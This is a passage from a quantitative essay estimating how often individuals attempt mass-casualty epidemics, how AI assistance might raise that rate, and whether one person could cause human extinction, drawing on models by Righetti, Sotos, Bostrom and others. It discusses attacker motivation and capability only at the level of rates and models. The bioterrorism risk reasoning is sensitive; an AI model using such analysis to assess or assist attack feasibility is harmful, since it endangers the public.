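| Science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic if they could | About 2.5 cases, 1970–2024 | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 0.0025 |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 158 between 1976 and 2018 | 0.015 |
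| All mass shootings in the US | 845 between 1976 and 2018 | 0.08 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 since 1970 | 0.3 |

The weapons cases are the closest match, but using them requires judging what each person would have done with better tools. The second row is based on a database by Rose Hadshar, who identified one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. Righetti also reviewed 15 case studies of people with murderous or apocalyptic aims and considered only about three close enough. From these he infers 0.5 to 3 people per generation among science graduates, or roughly 0.001 to 0.007 per million person-years.

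The correct presidential figure is one plot per 400 million person-years, as in Righetti's appendix, not 32 per 400 million, as in his summary. An average of 175 million American adults over nearly eighty years makes almost 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in that time come to about 0.0025 per million. The summary's rate, rounded to 0.1 per million, is forty times too high. It is also higher than the rate for all American mass shootings, although he thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings.

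From the sizes of online communities and the volume of internet searches, he also estimates that about 450,000 Americans hold views whose extreme version could justify causing an epidemic, such as misanthropy, apocalyptic belief or radical environmentalism. Most would never support violence, let alone commit it. To estimate how many would commit it, he uses movements with better data. About one in 6,300 American supporters of jihadist violence commits an extremist crime each year, and about one in 115,000 commits a killing. For far-right supporters of political murder, the figures are one in 22,000 and one in 650,000.

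Adjusted for how many violent believers would choose an epidemic, the median estimate is one attempt per ten years in the entire United States, or about 0.0005 per million person-years, with a 90% range of about 0.00003 to 0.008. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because it covers only three kinds of belief and leaves out everyone who acts without an ideology. This omission is serious because personal despair or hatred often seems to drive such people. But many members of these online communities are probably joking, which would make the estimate too high.

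### Two events in 200 million person-years

All of these rates depend on very few events. Righetti summarises the weapons cases as two in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. To see how much chance alone could affect this figure, we can assume that attempts are independent and occur at a constant average rate, so the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. Two or fewer events would then occur only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 7.2, and two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.24. The 95% interval for the expected number is therefore 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 200 million person-years gives a rate between about 0.0012 and 0.036 per million, a thirtyfold range.

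The denominator is also wrong. Righetti says the same two cases occurred over thirty years among about 20 million science graduates, or 600 million person-years. That lowers the estimate to 0.0033 per million person-years, with an interval of 0.0004 to 0.012, which still includes his original 0.01. He also gets 0.01 in his appendix by counting every science graduate who sought a biological weapon, whether or not they might have wanted an epidemic.

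The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in choosing which cases to count. The two cases might not belong, and adding a third would raise the estimate by half. The interval also assumes that attempts are independent, but terrorism tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries, for instance, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. If one widely reported attack inspired several others, thirty years with few attempts would be a poor guide to the next ten.

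### The rates Righetti adopts

Righetti divides people with enough money to make an attempt into three groups by training, and gives each its own rate.

| Group | People worldwide | Attempts per million person-years (90% range) | Implied attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.045 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.6 |
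| Others | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 2 |

To support the higher rate for biologists, Righetti cites the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people. The FBI's suspect was a government microbiologist, although his suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine research.

Righetti's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million person-years, looks too high on the evidence he presents. It is about halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between his 0.01 for the weapons cases and his 0.1 for violent acts. Correcting both denominators lowers those figures to about 0.003 and 0.0025, and a value between them would be about a tenth of the rate he adopts. In his appendix, he estimates an even lower rate of 0.001, with a range of 0.0002 to 0.02, so the rate he adopts is above the top of that range.

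If the rates hold for everyone in each group, the last column of the table implies between two and three serious attempts a year, or about 80 in thirty years, but only about two are on the public record. The rates may be too high, or most attempts may never become public. It may also be that people who have no hope of succeeding seldom try, so that a group's rate applies only to its capable members.

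Righetti has some evidence that cases are missing from the public record. American authorities have no general duty to report an ideological plot that state or local police have stopped. For one poison that recurs in criminal cases, the public record shows about eight incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists he spoke to believed that more than ten people a year there intend to use it, which is over thirty times as many. An undercount of that size would account for most of the difference between two attempts and 80. But the poison is much easier to obtain than the means of causing an epidemic, and the specialists' belief is unverified.

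Forecasters gave far higher estimates. In a 2025 survey that Righetti worked on, Williams and colleagues questioned 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). They asked what proportion of trained biologists, and of people without that training, would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to cause an epidemic that would kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti summarises the answers as about one in 100,000 for trained biologists and one in ten million for everyone else, with a very wide spread. Two respondents said one in a thousand, which would mean 150 attempts a year even if they meant only the 150,000 biologists. Righetti suspects that some people misread the question and treats the results as an upper bound.

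He is right to discount them, because people find it very hard to tell one in a hundred thousand from one in ten million by intuition. Five superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in that survey later reviewed his model. Their median rate for science graduates was about three times his, at 0.01 to 1 per million. They had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their estimate does not independently support a rate of that size.

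### How long people keep trying

An attempt that ends after five weeks poses little danger if the work takes a year. Righetti therefore estimates what fraction of the people who spend a month on an attempt would continue.

| Time spent | His estimate (90% range) | Survey of forecasters | Past plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% (20–60%) | 35% | 46–58% |
| 6 months | 16% (7–40%) | 15% | 37–64% |
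| 12 months | 8% (2–30%) | 5% | 5–45% |
| 24 months | 4% (1–20%) | 1% | 5–25% |

In his estimates, about half of the people drop out each time the required effort doubles, so the share who last t months is roughly 1/t. This gives 33% at three months, 8.3% at twelve and 4.2% at twenty-four. Under this rule, the longer people have worked, the less likely they are to stop in any given month. After one month, a person has an even chance of lasting another month, and after a year, an even chance of lasting another year.

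The figures for past plots come from bombings and crimes involving biological agents, and they probably overstate how long plotters persist. A plot usually enters a database because it led to an attack or an arrest, so people who lost interest after six weeks are missing. One study that Righetti cites found that lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, but they may have done very little on most of those days. As a further check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, though he admits that these are weak comparisons.

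At a rate of 0.03 per million a year, 20 million science graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year lasting at least a month. Based on the curve, 8% of those would last a year, or about one every two decades. At the corrected rate of about 0.003 per million, there would be about one year-long attempt every two centuries.

AI could also raise the risk without changing what anyone wants, by shortening the task so that fewer people give up. On this curve, 8% of those who begin a twelve-month task will still be working at the end. If AI cuts the time to three months, 32% will be. Righetti concludes that an AI system would make little difference to graduates' overall chance of success unless it helped people who now give up after three to six months. His estimate of how many people are able to succeed already accounts for persistence, so multiplying it by the curve would count persistence twice.

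### Is the wish rare, or were the means out of reach?

There have been few attempts to cause a mass-casualty epidemic, and people disagree about why. If hardly anyone wants to cause one, giving more people the means will add few attempts. But if many people would like to and have seen no way of doing it, AI could lead to more attempts than the historical rate suggests.

Some evidence suggests that the wish to cause an epidemic is rare. Simpler attacks serve most terrorists' purposes better, and a disease that spreads would kill their own supporters. Both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread. COVID-19 showed how much damage an epidemic can do, yet neither group appears to have become more interested in causing one.

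But difficulty may have deterred some people from trying. Righetti notes that many people attribute the lack of successful attacks with infectious pathogens to how hard such attacks are, and that lone actors generally choose simple plots. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with biological weapons before it turned to a chemical one. A lone actor also has fewer allies to protect than al-Qaeda does, so individuals may not share the reluctance of organised groups.

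The best available evidence on attempt rates comes from people who already have most of the skills. If lack of means is the main obstacle, they should make attempts far more often than anyone else. Assuming their number stayed at today's 150,000, trained biologists account for 4.5 million person-years over the past thirty years. An attempt rate of ten per million person-years, as in the survey of forecasters, would have produced about 45 attempts, and Righetti's rate of 0.3 would have produced one or two. If there were none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.7 per million, which rules out the forecasters' figure but not Righetti's.

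This test has limited power. Righetti thinks only about 22,000 of these biologists could carry out the whole attack, and counting only them raises the upper limit to about 4.5 per million. Long training may also filter out the people most likely to want such an attack, so biologists may be a poor guide to what everyone else would do with the same abilities.

Airline pilots also already have the means to kill many people. About six have deliberately crashed commercial flights since 1970, or roughly one per three million pilot-years. That is a hundred times the corrected rate for epidemics, so some people evidently will commit mass murder when it takes a few minutes and no preparation. But these pilots were also killing themselves, and nothing suggests that they would have worked for months to kill strangers in other countries.

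Abandoned attempts would be better evidence. If difficulty stops people, many should have looked into such an attack, started on it and given up. The public database that Righetti used lists only three plots at that early stage, which he thinks is an undercount. Police and intelligence agencies may know of more. AI companies could also check whether serious planning increases as models improve while the share of users who express a wish to kill everyone stays level. That would suggest that a lack of means was probably the obstacle. Investigators could search the writings of past mass killers for the same wish, since someone who had it may have used a gun only because nothing deadlier was available. One of the two Columbine school shooters, for example, wrote about his hatred of humans.

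Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much AI would raise the attempt rate depends heavily on how much each contributes. Righetti doubles the graduates' attempt rate when AI raises their chance of success in the laboratory from about 1% to 11%. But he also gives biologists, whose chance is about 20%, a rate ten times that of graduates, partly because they are more likely to succeed. If the prospect of success accounts for most of that tenfold difference, AI should much more than double the graduates' rate. If the difference is mostly because biologists are more likely to think of this kind of attack, doubling may be about right, at least until publicity about AI gives other people the same idea. No published data separate these two effects.

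### From epidemics to extinction

Someone can want to cause an epidemic without wanting human extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, RISE, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are four of the seven cases in Hadshar's database, and all four wanted some people to survive. Righetti's attempt rate would include every attempt to kill everyone with an epidemic, but also many attempts with smaller aims, so his rates should be upper bounds for omnicide by this route. They don't cover attempts with other kinds of weapon.

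If none of the recorded attempts by science graduates was meant to kill everyone, there were zero such attempts in 600 million person-years. The 95% upper limit on the rate is then 0.005 attempts per million person-years, or about one per decade among 20 million graduates. A rate a thousand times lower would also be consistent with the record.

Even this limit could be too low, either because cases were missed or because what people want could change. The limit is based on a period when killing everyone was not a realistic plan. Someone who now has only a vague hatred of humanity might form the intention once a plan seemed possible. The Palm Springs bombing gives some reason to take this seriously. The bomber wanted all life to end but attacked a single clinic, and we don't know what he would have tried with greater means.

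## How does the risk grow as more people gain the means?

The danger depends on how many people could carry out an attack and how often each of them would try. Few people can make a nuclear weapon, because it takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

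Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from materials such as glass and batteries. He doubts that governments could have kept the method secret for long, since other scientists would have rediscovered it, and governments could hardly have removed all the glass and batteries from the world. Nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In the real world, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom credits this partly to international treaties and efforts to stop the weapons spreading, but he also thinks humanity was lucky that the weapons are hard to make.

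### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world greatly strengthens its policing or its global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He reasons partly that any large population includes an "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. This figure is a judgement, and it includes people who would destroy a city but would not want everyone dead.

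His threshold for devastation is also far below extinction. He sets it at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would pass this threshold because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. No one could reach the threshold alone, and many people outside the cities might survive.

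The number of attackers needed to end civilisation depends on how much harm each can do. Bostrom imagines a five-person team with moderate skills that needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. In that case, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could kill billions of people with a single attack, he expects civilisation would end within a few years, because one such team would be enough. In the second case, the main effect of more people having the means is that the attack is likely to come sooner.

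### A formula for survival

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) models this risk with two inputs. E is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, including the means to deliver the weapon. P is each one's probability of using those means in a given year. Sotos assumes that E and P stay constant and that the first use ends civilisation.

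The earlier formula for repeated risks applies here too. E actors over y years make Ey trials, so if the actors are independent, the chance that none of them uses the means is:

(1 − P)^(Ey)

We find the median survival time by setting this expression equal to one half and solving for y, which gives ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP).

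For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E, the number of able actors, at about two: the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median survival time to be at least 1,000 years, each leader's annual probability of causing the catastrophe could be no higher than 0.00035, or about one in 2,900. With 100,000 able actors, each one's annual probability would have to be below about one in 140 million.

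To estimate how large E might become, Sotos counted the names on eight years of scientific articles about genetic techniques. He found about 1.56 million, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more articles. He calls the smaller figure a maximum because some authors publish under several names, but it could also be too low, since splitting a person's articles between two names can leave both below five. The bigger problem is that writing about genetics is very different from being able to end civilisation, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. The count gives an idea of how many people might gain the ability if some new technique made it easy for specialists.

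The table applies his formula to that count and to a population ten times as large.

| Able actors (E) | Annual probability for each (P) | Median survival | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179,765 | One in a billion | 3,900 years | 1.8% |
| 1,797,650 | One in a billion | 390 years | 16% |
| 179,765 | One in ten million | 39 years | 83% |
| 1,797,650 | One in ten million | 3.9 years | Over 99.99% |

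A tenfold increase in E always cuts the median to a tenth. Its effect on the risk over a century depends on how high the risk already is. In the first pair of rows, the risk rises about ninefold, from 1.8% to 16%, but a risk that starts at 83% can't rise much.

The choice between the two values of P therefore matters a great deal, and the record of attempts gives some guidance. One in ten million per year (0.1 per million person-years) is about twenty times the upper limit calculated earlier for attempts by science graduates to kill everyone, while one in a billion is below that limit. The limit may not hold once people have the means. Sotos's P also covers accidents and recklessness, which would make it higher than a rate for deliberate attacks.

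Planning for the median would mean accepting a 50% chance of disaster, so Sotos also calculates how long the risk takes to reach 1%, which is about one seventieth of the median. If a million people worked every day with a technology that could end civilisation, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the total risk below 1% for ten years. He thinks human nature may make that impossible.

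All these figures assume that E stays the same. If E grows by 2% a year, Sotos's correction shortens the median of 3,900 years to about 220, and the median of 39 years to about 29. AI could make E grow much faster. If E doubled every year, the median of 3,900 years would fall to about 11, and by then nearly half a billion people would have the means. That is still less than the world's population, though E could not keep doubling for long.

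### Cooper's repeated attacks

Sotos generalised a model that Cooper published in 2013, in which a single attack doesn't wipe out humanity. As Sotos describes it, Cooper started with ten billion people and let the population grow by 2% a year. Each person had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing something that would kill half of humanity on average. Cooper counted humanity as extinct when fewer than 4,000 people remained, and found that extinction took 8,000 years on average.

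These inputs are hard to reconcile with the result that humanity would last 8,000 years. If ten billion people each had a one in ten million chance of attacking, there would be about 1,000 attacks in the first year, and 22 attacks that each killed half of the survivors would leave fewer than 4,000 people.

One possible explanation is that every attack also kills potential attackers. After ten attacks, which would take about a year, about ten million people would be left, and they would make only about one attack a year. At about 290,000 people, attacks would come about 35 years apart, which is also how long a population growing at 2% a year takes to double. The survivors could then replace their losses and last for a long time. Sotos's summary does not show whether Cooper's simulation behaved like this. If it did, the 8,000 years would be how long a small remnant survived after civilisation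 had collapsed almost immediately.

Cooper at least treats the difference between catastrophe and extinction as something to calculate. Sotos points out that his formula can also be applied to extinction, but E must then include only actors who could kill everyone. That number could be far smaller than the number who could end civilisation, or even zero.

### When attacks fail or come in waves

Sotos assumes that every use of the means has its full effect. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to multiply P by the chance that a use does. If that chance were one in a thousand, the median of 39 years would become 39,000 years.

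Past attacks suggest that the chance of full success could be very low. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on earlier studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, which found that attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. If this pattern continued indefinitely, an attack would have a 0.0014% chance of killing more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks on that scale eventually lead to extinction, the annual risk is about 1.4 in a million. The paper calls this extrapolation naive, with good reason, because it applies a pattern from attacks that killed relatively few people to attacks millions of times larger. Still, in Sotos's model one attack a year would mean the end within a year, and the difference between the two estimates shows how much his result depends on assuming that no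 attack fails.

The formula also treats the actors as independent, although real attackers copy one another and respond to the same events. For a given average number of attacks, this clustering makes it more likely that none happens. Suppose we expect ten attacks over a century. If they are independent, the chance of a century with none is about 0.005%. If they always come in waves of ten, we should expect one wave per century, and the chance of none is 37%.

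Imitation could also raise the average. Bostrom expects that after someone destroyed a city with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would see this as something a person could do. An attack that failed to kill everyone might likewise lead others to try. Sotos's model leaves this out because it stops at the first attack.

### Two reasons for a spread in P

People who are able to attack are not all equally likely to do so. Sotos argues that if this likelihood, P, varies around an average, survival times will be even shorter than his formula predicts, so his results are the best case for that average. This is true if P differs from person to person, but not if the variation represents our uncertainty about a single value that applies to everyone.

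Differences between people can change the risk even when the average P stays the same. Suppose 100,000 able actors have an average P of one in 100,000. If they are all alike, the chance of surviving a year is about 37%. If one of them is certain to attack and the others never would, the chance of survival is zero. Smaller differences hardly matter. If half of the actors have no chance of attacking and the other half have twice the average, the chance of survival is still about 37%.

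Now suppose that all 100,000 actors have the same P, and we consider it equally likely to be one in ten billion or one in a million. If P is one in ten billion, the chance of surviving a century is 99.9%. If it is one in a million, the chance is about 0.005%. Our overall estimate should be the average of these two chances, or about 50%. Averaging the two values of P first would give about one in two million, and putting that into the formula would give a survival chance of only 0.7%.

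The second method goes wrong because risk cannot exceed 100%. Once P is high enough to make disaster almost certain, a higher P barely raises the risk, but it still pulls up the average. If the low value of P is correct, humanity could survive. Multiplying E by a single best guess for P can therefore greatly overstate the risk over long periods.

This mistake makes little difference when the risk is small. With ten able people instead of 100,000, both methods give a risk of about 0.05% over the century, and with 100 both give about 0.5%. In this range the risk is proportional to the number of able people, but at 100,000 it no longer is. Increasing the number tenfold to a million would raise the risk only from about 50% to 50.5%, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that P is high, and if it is, 100,000 people are already enough to make extinction almost certain.

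Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about technology. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from widely available weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. We don't know how destructive such a technology would be, so devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one attacker to many thousands. He treats each order of magnitude in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range covering three orders of magnitude and 5% of one covering six, matching his estimate. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of people with the means would also have a modest effect.

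Bostrom's argument applies once a dangerous technology is widely available. He thinks closer screening of job applicants could noticeably reduce the risk while only people in a few specialised laboratories can use the technology. Giving more people the means therefore increases the risk more early on, when the group is still small enough to watch.

If P is uncertain, survival is also evidence about it. In the example with 100,000 actors, surviving ten years would reduce the probability that P is one in a million from 50% to 27%. Our estimate of the risk for the following year would fall from 4.8% to 2.6%, even though nothing about the actors had changed. The anthropic shadow weakens this inference, since nobody would be around to observe an extinction. Failed attempts would be better evidence about P, because people can count them.

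Sotos built his model to explain why nobody has detected an alien civilisation, and the same reasoning weakens his explanation. He calculated that only one civilisation in 10^24 would remain after 80 times the median lifetime, but this assumes that they all have the same E and P. If one in a million had a P close to zero, roughly one in a million would remain.

### People who seek the means in order to use them

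Sotos briefly considers an actor who learns how to end civilisation in order to do it. That actor's P is 1, so the median survival time of civilisation falls to zero. He presents this as an extreme example of how P varies between actors, but it may be the most relevant case for AI.

The authors he counted spent years studying genetics, nearly all of them to do research or treat disease. Very few people would go through that training just to kill everyone, so it is reasonable to treat the authors as a roughly ordinary group with a low average P. If people could gain the same ability in a few months with help from an AI system, it would attract a different group, and those who already wanted to kill everyone would have the strongest reason to make the effort.

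Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one person in a billion is omnicidal, or eight people worldwide, and that AI gives each of them a 10% chance of gaining the means. On average, this adds 0.8 people to the capable population. If they had the same P as Sotos's 179,765 authors, adding them would make no visible difference to the median. But these people are omnicidal, and the chance that at least one of the eight gains the means is 57%.

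The number of people with the means can be a poor guide to the risk. A million more competent biologists might add less danger than one more capable person who wants to kill everyone. A better estimate would use how often people who already want everyone dead gain the means to try, and how often their attacks would succeed. If one such person attacked each year and one attack in a thousand succeeded, humanity's median survival time would be about 690 years, however many other people had the means.

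*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, a blog post by jefftk, gives a related reason to expect the future to differ from the past. A wider range of people will attempt a catastrophic attack as the knowledge, talent, motivation and resources it requires decline. Shorter work requires less motivation because, as the estimates of persistence showed, fewer people give up on it. The post argues that the number of capable graduate students was already growing without language models, so AI would speed up an existing trend.

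Nobody knows how strong this selection would be. The murderous people who gained access might be too disorganised to use it, and safeguards could stop them more often than they stop other people. Measurements of uplift in ordinary volunteers would not reveal either effect, because the volunteers don't want to kill anyone.

### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

Sotos's formula starts with people who already have the means. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models how actors acquire them. In this model, an actor has to complete a chain of steps. The probability of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest. Power is distributed very unequally, with many weak actors and very few strong ones.

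As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, while ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

| Number of steps | Expected successes among weak actors | Expected successes among powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 |

When an attack takes ten steps, weak actors almost never succeed, even though they are ten thousand times as numerous as powerful ones. By the time the number falls to four, weak actors as a group already succeed more often. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern for attacks with biological weapons. The most likely perpetrator would be a powerful actor, but weak actors can quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls.

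In this example, AI could help weak actors by removing steps or by making each step easier. If it raised their chance of success at each of ten steps from 10% to 30%, their expected number of successes would rise about 59,000-fold, to 0.6. Small improvements at every step can therefore raise the risk more than a large improvement at one step.

For extinction, the comparison depends on which actors want to kill everyone. The powerful actors in such models are mainly states, whose leaders want to stay in power and so need people to rule. If none of the ten powerful actors wants to kill everyone, any attempt at extinction will come from a weak actor, whether there are three steps or ten. The number of steps then determines how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not who would make it.

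### One very hard step

Sandberg and Nelson find that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most. Montague (2023) bases an objection on this point in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, claiming that one step in developing a new biological weapon with worldwide effects is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. That step takes slow, expensive work in the real world, which the developer would have to repeat each time the design changed. Montague concludes that only a well-funded organisation that intended harm could manage this, so lone actors and careless amateurs could not cause such a catastrophe.

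Montague argues that AI would make little difference because the developer lacks data about a complicated environment, and neither intelligence nor computing power can replace those data. In the example above, suppose that weak actors have a one in a million chance of passing one of the ten steps. Even if AI made the other nine certain, the expected number of successes among all 100,000 weak actors would be only 0.1. If Montague is right, the number of lone actors who could cause a global catastrophe with a newly designed weapon will stay close to zero. Sotos's count of authors would then be irrelevant to the risk from individuals.

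Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but it extends their model more than it refutes it. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson already make the point about the hardest step. They also name powerful actors as the most likely perpetrators and say that weak ones could overtake them if the number of steps fell, whereas Montague reads them as arguing that weak actors, taken together, make up most of the danger. In a later article with Rebecca Hersman, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson welcomes AI companies' attention to pandemics but criticises the wider field for concentrating on lone terrorists and neglecting states and organised groups.

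*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* is much closer to the position that Montague attributes to them. It argues that past attacks were rare and weak mostly because of technical limits, and that most of the danger will come from the many people and groups that would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. It disagrees with Montague largely about whether the hardest step will remain hard.

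Montague's multiplier is an estimate, and nobody has measured it. It is plausible that a weapon's behaviour in a complex environment can't be predicted from its design, but that doesn't establish that the gap is ten thousandfold rather than tenfold. Montague also accepts that one person could develop a weapon and another use it. A lone actor who stole a finished weapon from a capable organisation, or was given one, would skip the hardest step. The barrier would then depend on how well a few organisations guarded their work, which is weaker protection than a technical limit.

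Even so, the objection should lower estimates that count everyone with relevant training as capable. Even if better AI increased the number of people Righetti counts as capable elevenfold, as he estimates it could, the number able to cause extinction could stay at zero.

### Could mistakes be more dangerous than malice?

Everyone who has the means could use them by accident, but only a few would use them on purpose. In *Error and Terror*, Torres imagines a world of ten billion people who all want humanity to survive and who each have a button that would destroy it. If each person has a one in 100 million chance of pressing it by mistake, we should expect about 100 presses. Malicious people could also make mistakes, setting off a disaster earlier or larger than they intended.

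A larger group doesn't necessarily cause more disasters, because each member may be less likely to cause one. Suppose one in a billion people with the means would deliberately destroy humanity in a given year. Accidents would then be the greater danger if each person with the means had more than a one in a billion chance per year of doing so by mistake. If the means were a button on a phone, the chance of a mistake would surely be higher than that.

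Real attacks are less like pressing a button. The chain model suggests that an accident can replace one or two deliberate steps but is unlikely to replace ten in the right order. Montague similarly argues that developing a new weapon requires someone to learn from each test and deliberately change the design. Mistakes are therefore most likely to be the larger danger when the means are simple to use or already exist, for example in a laboratory that stores something dangerous. Malice is the more likely cause when a disaster takes long, deliberate work.

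Sotos's P includes greed, stupidity and faulty design as well as hatred, so his survival times don't measure the danger from malice alone. If nine out of ten disasters in his model were accidents, the median time until a deliberate one would be ten times the median he calculates.

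## Could one person kill everyone?

Someone who can launch a devastating attack may still be unable to kill everyone. The last of the six terms, the conditional extinction probability, covers this step, and no other term is based on less data. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the research on every cause that scholars take seriously and points out that humans differ so much from other species that no past extinction offers a close comparison.

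### How many people would survive?

The table shows how many of eight billion people would be left after catastrophes of different sizes.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion |
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Cooper's model of repeated attacks used a similar figure, counting humanity as extinct below 4,000. If these figures are right, humanity could recover even if only one person in a million survived, or about 8,000 people. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 10,000 times as many survivors as that. The chance that someone kills 99% of humanity is therefore a poor guide to the chance that they kill everyone.

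A nuclear war could kill billions of people without causing human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Almost three billion people might still be alive. Another team expects less smoke and a milder outcome.

The chance that nobody survives a catastrophe depends on whether people's fates are linked. If each person had a one in a million chance of living, independently of everyone else, about 8,000 people would survive, and the chance of no survivors would be practically zero. But people in the same place tend to live or die together. Suppose that 100 isolated communities each have a 5% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 99.4% if their fates are independent, but only 5% if either all of them survive or none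 do.

People live on remote islands, in deserts and near the poles, and they grow or catch their food in different ways. They also vary in age, health and immunity, so a disease that kills most of those who catch it usually spares some. People also change their behaviour when they see others dying. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, cites an estimate that measures such as restrictions on movement in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, before vaccines were available. Vermeer expects that some communities would inevitably isolate themselves if a pandemic threatened the whole species. A slower catastrophe would give people more time to isolate themselves and look for treatments.

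The record of natural disease supports this. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, the worst case ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, and even there people survived. Among animals, infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. According to Thorstad, researchers have confirmed only one mammal extinction from disease, that of a rat on small, remote Christmas Island. None of these diseases was the work of someone who wanted to kill everyone, so they are weaker evidence about a deliberate attack.

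Survivors would also have to stay alive and have children. The RAND report on extinction and AI, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, warns that a much smaller population could be viable and still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

That later risk is uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of wiping humans out. At that rate, a small remnant would face a risk of about 1% over 10,000 years. The estimate is relevant to a remnant because humans were few and had little technology for most of that record. But it may understate the risk, since several species within the genus died out. Unlike early humans, survivors of a modern catastrophe might also not know how to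 feed themselves without shops, fuel or electricity, and they might inherit a damaged environment.

### Attack, sabotage and side effects

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could do harm on this scale. The first is an attack meant to destroy humanity, either directly or by provoking states into doing it. The second, which they call an existential spoiler, is the sabotage of something that protects humanity against a separate threat. The third, which they call systemic harm, is an attack with ordinary aims that happens to leave the world less able to deal with other dangers. The table summarises their discussion.

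| Pathway | Must the attacker want everyone dead? | Ability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | Extraordinary | Lower for a direct attack, high for one that works through states |
| Sabotage | Not always | Usually modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | No | Anything from low to high | High |

Of the weapons that exist today, only biological ones seem even plausibly within reach of terrorists working alone, and experts disagree about whether terrorists could ever use them to their most extreme potential. Terrorists with a nuclear weapon could devastate a city, but they could not plausibly obtain enough of them to threaten the species. Provoking a nuclear war would depend on how leaders reacted during a crisis. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, so this route is much more likely to end in collapse than in extinction.

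Sabotage is unusual because the saboteur may not need to injure anyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a member of an apocalyptic group who works inside the space agency and wrecks a mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. This could kill everyone only if such an asteroid were coming, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of an impact this century by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide at about 1 in 120,000. Even if a saboteur were always in place and every such impact caused extinction, sabotage would add at most about 1 in 120,000 to the century's risk. It could add more where the underlying threat is more likely, and Kallenborn and Ackerman mention the safeguards on a future superintelligent AI as one possible target.

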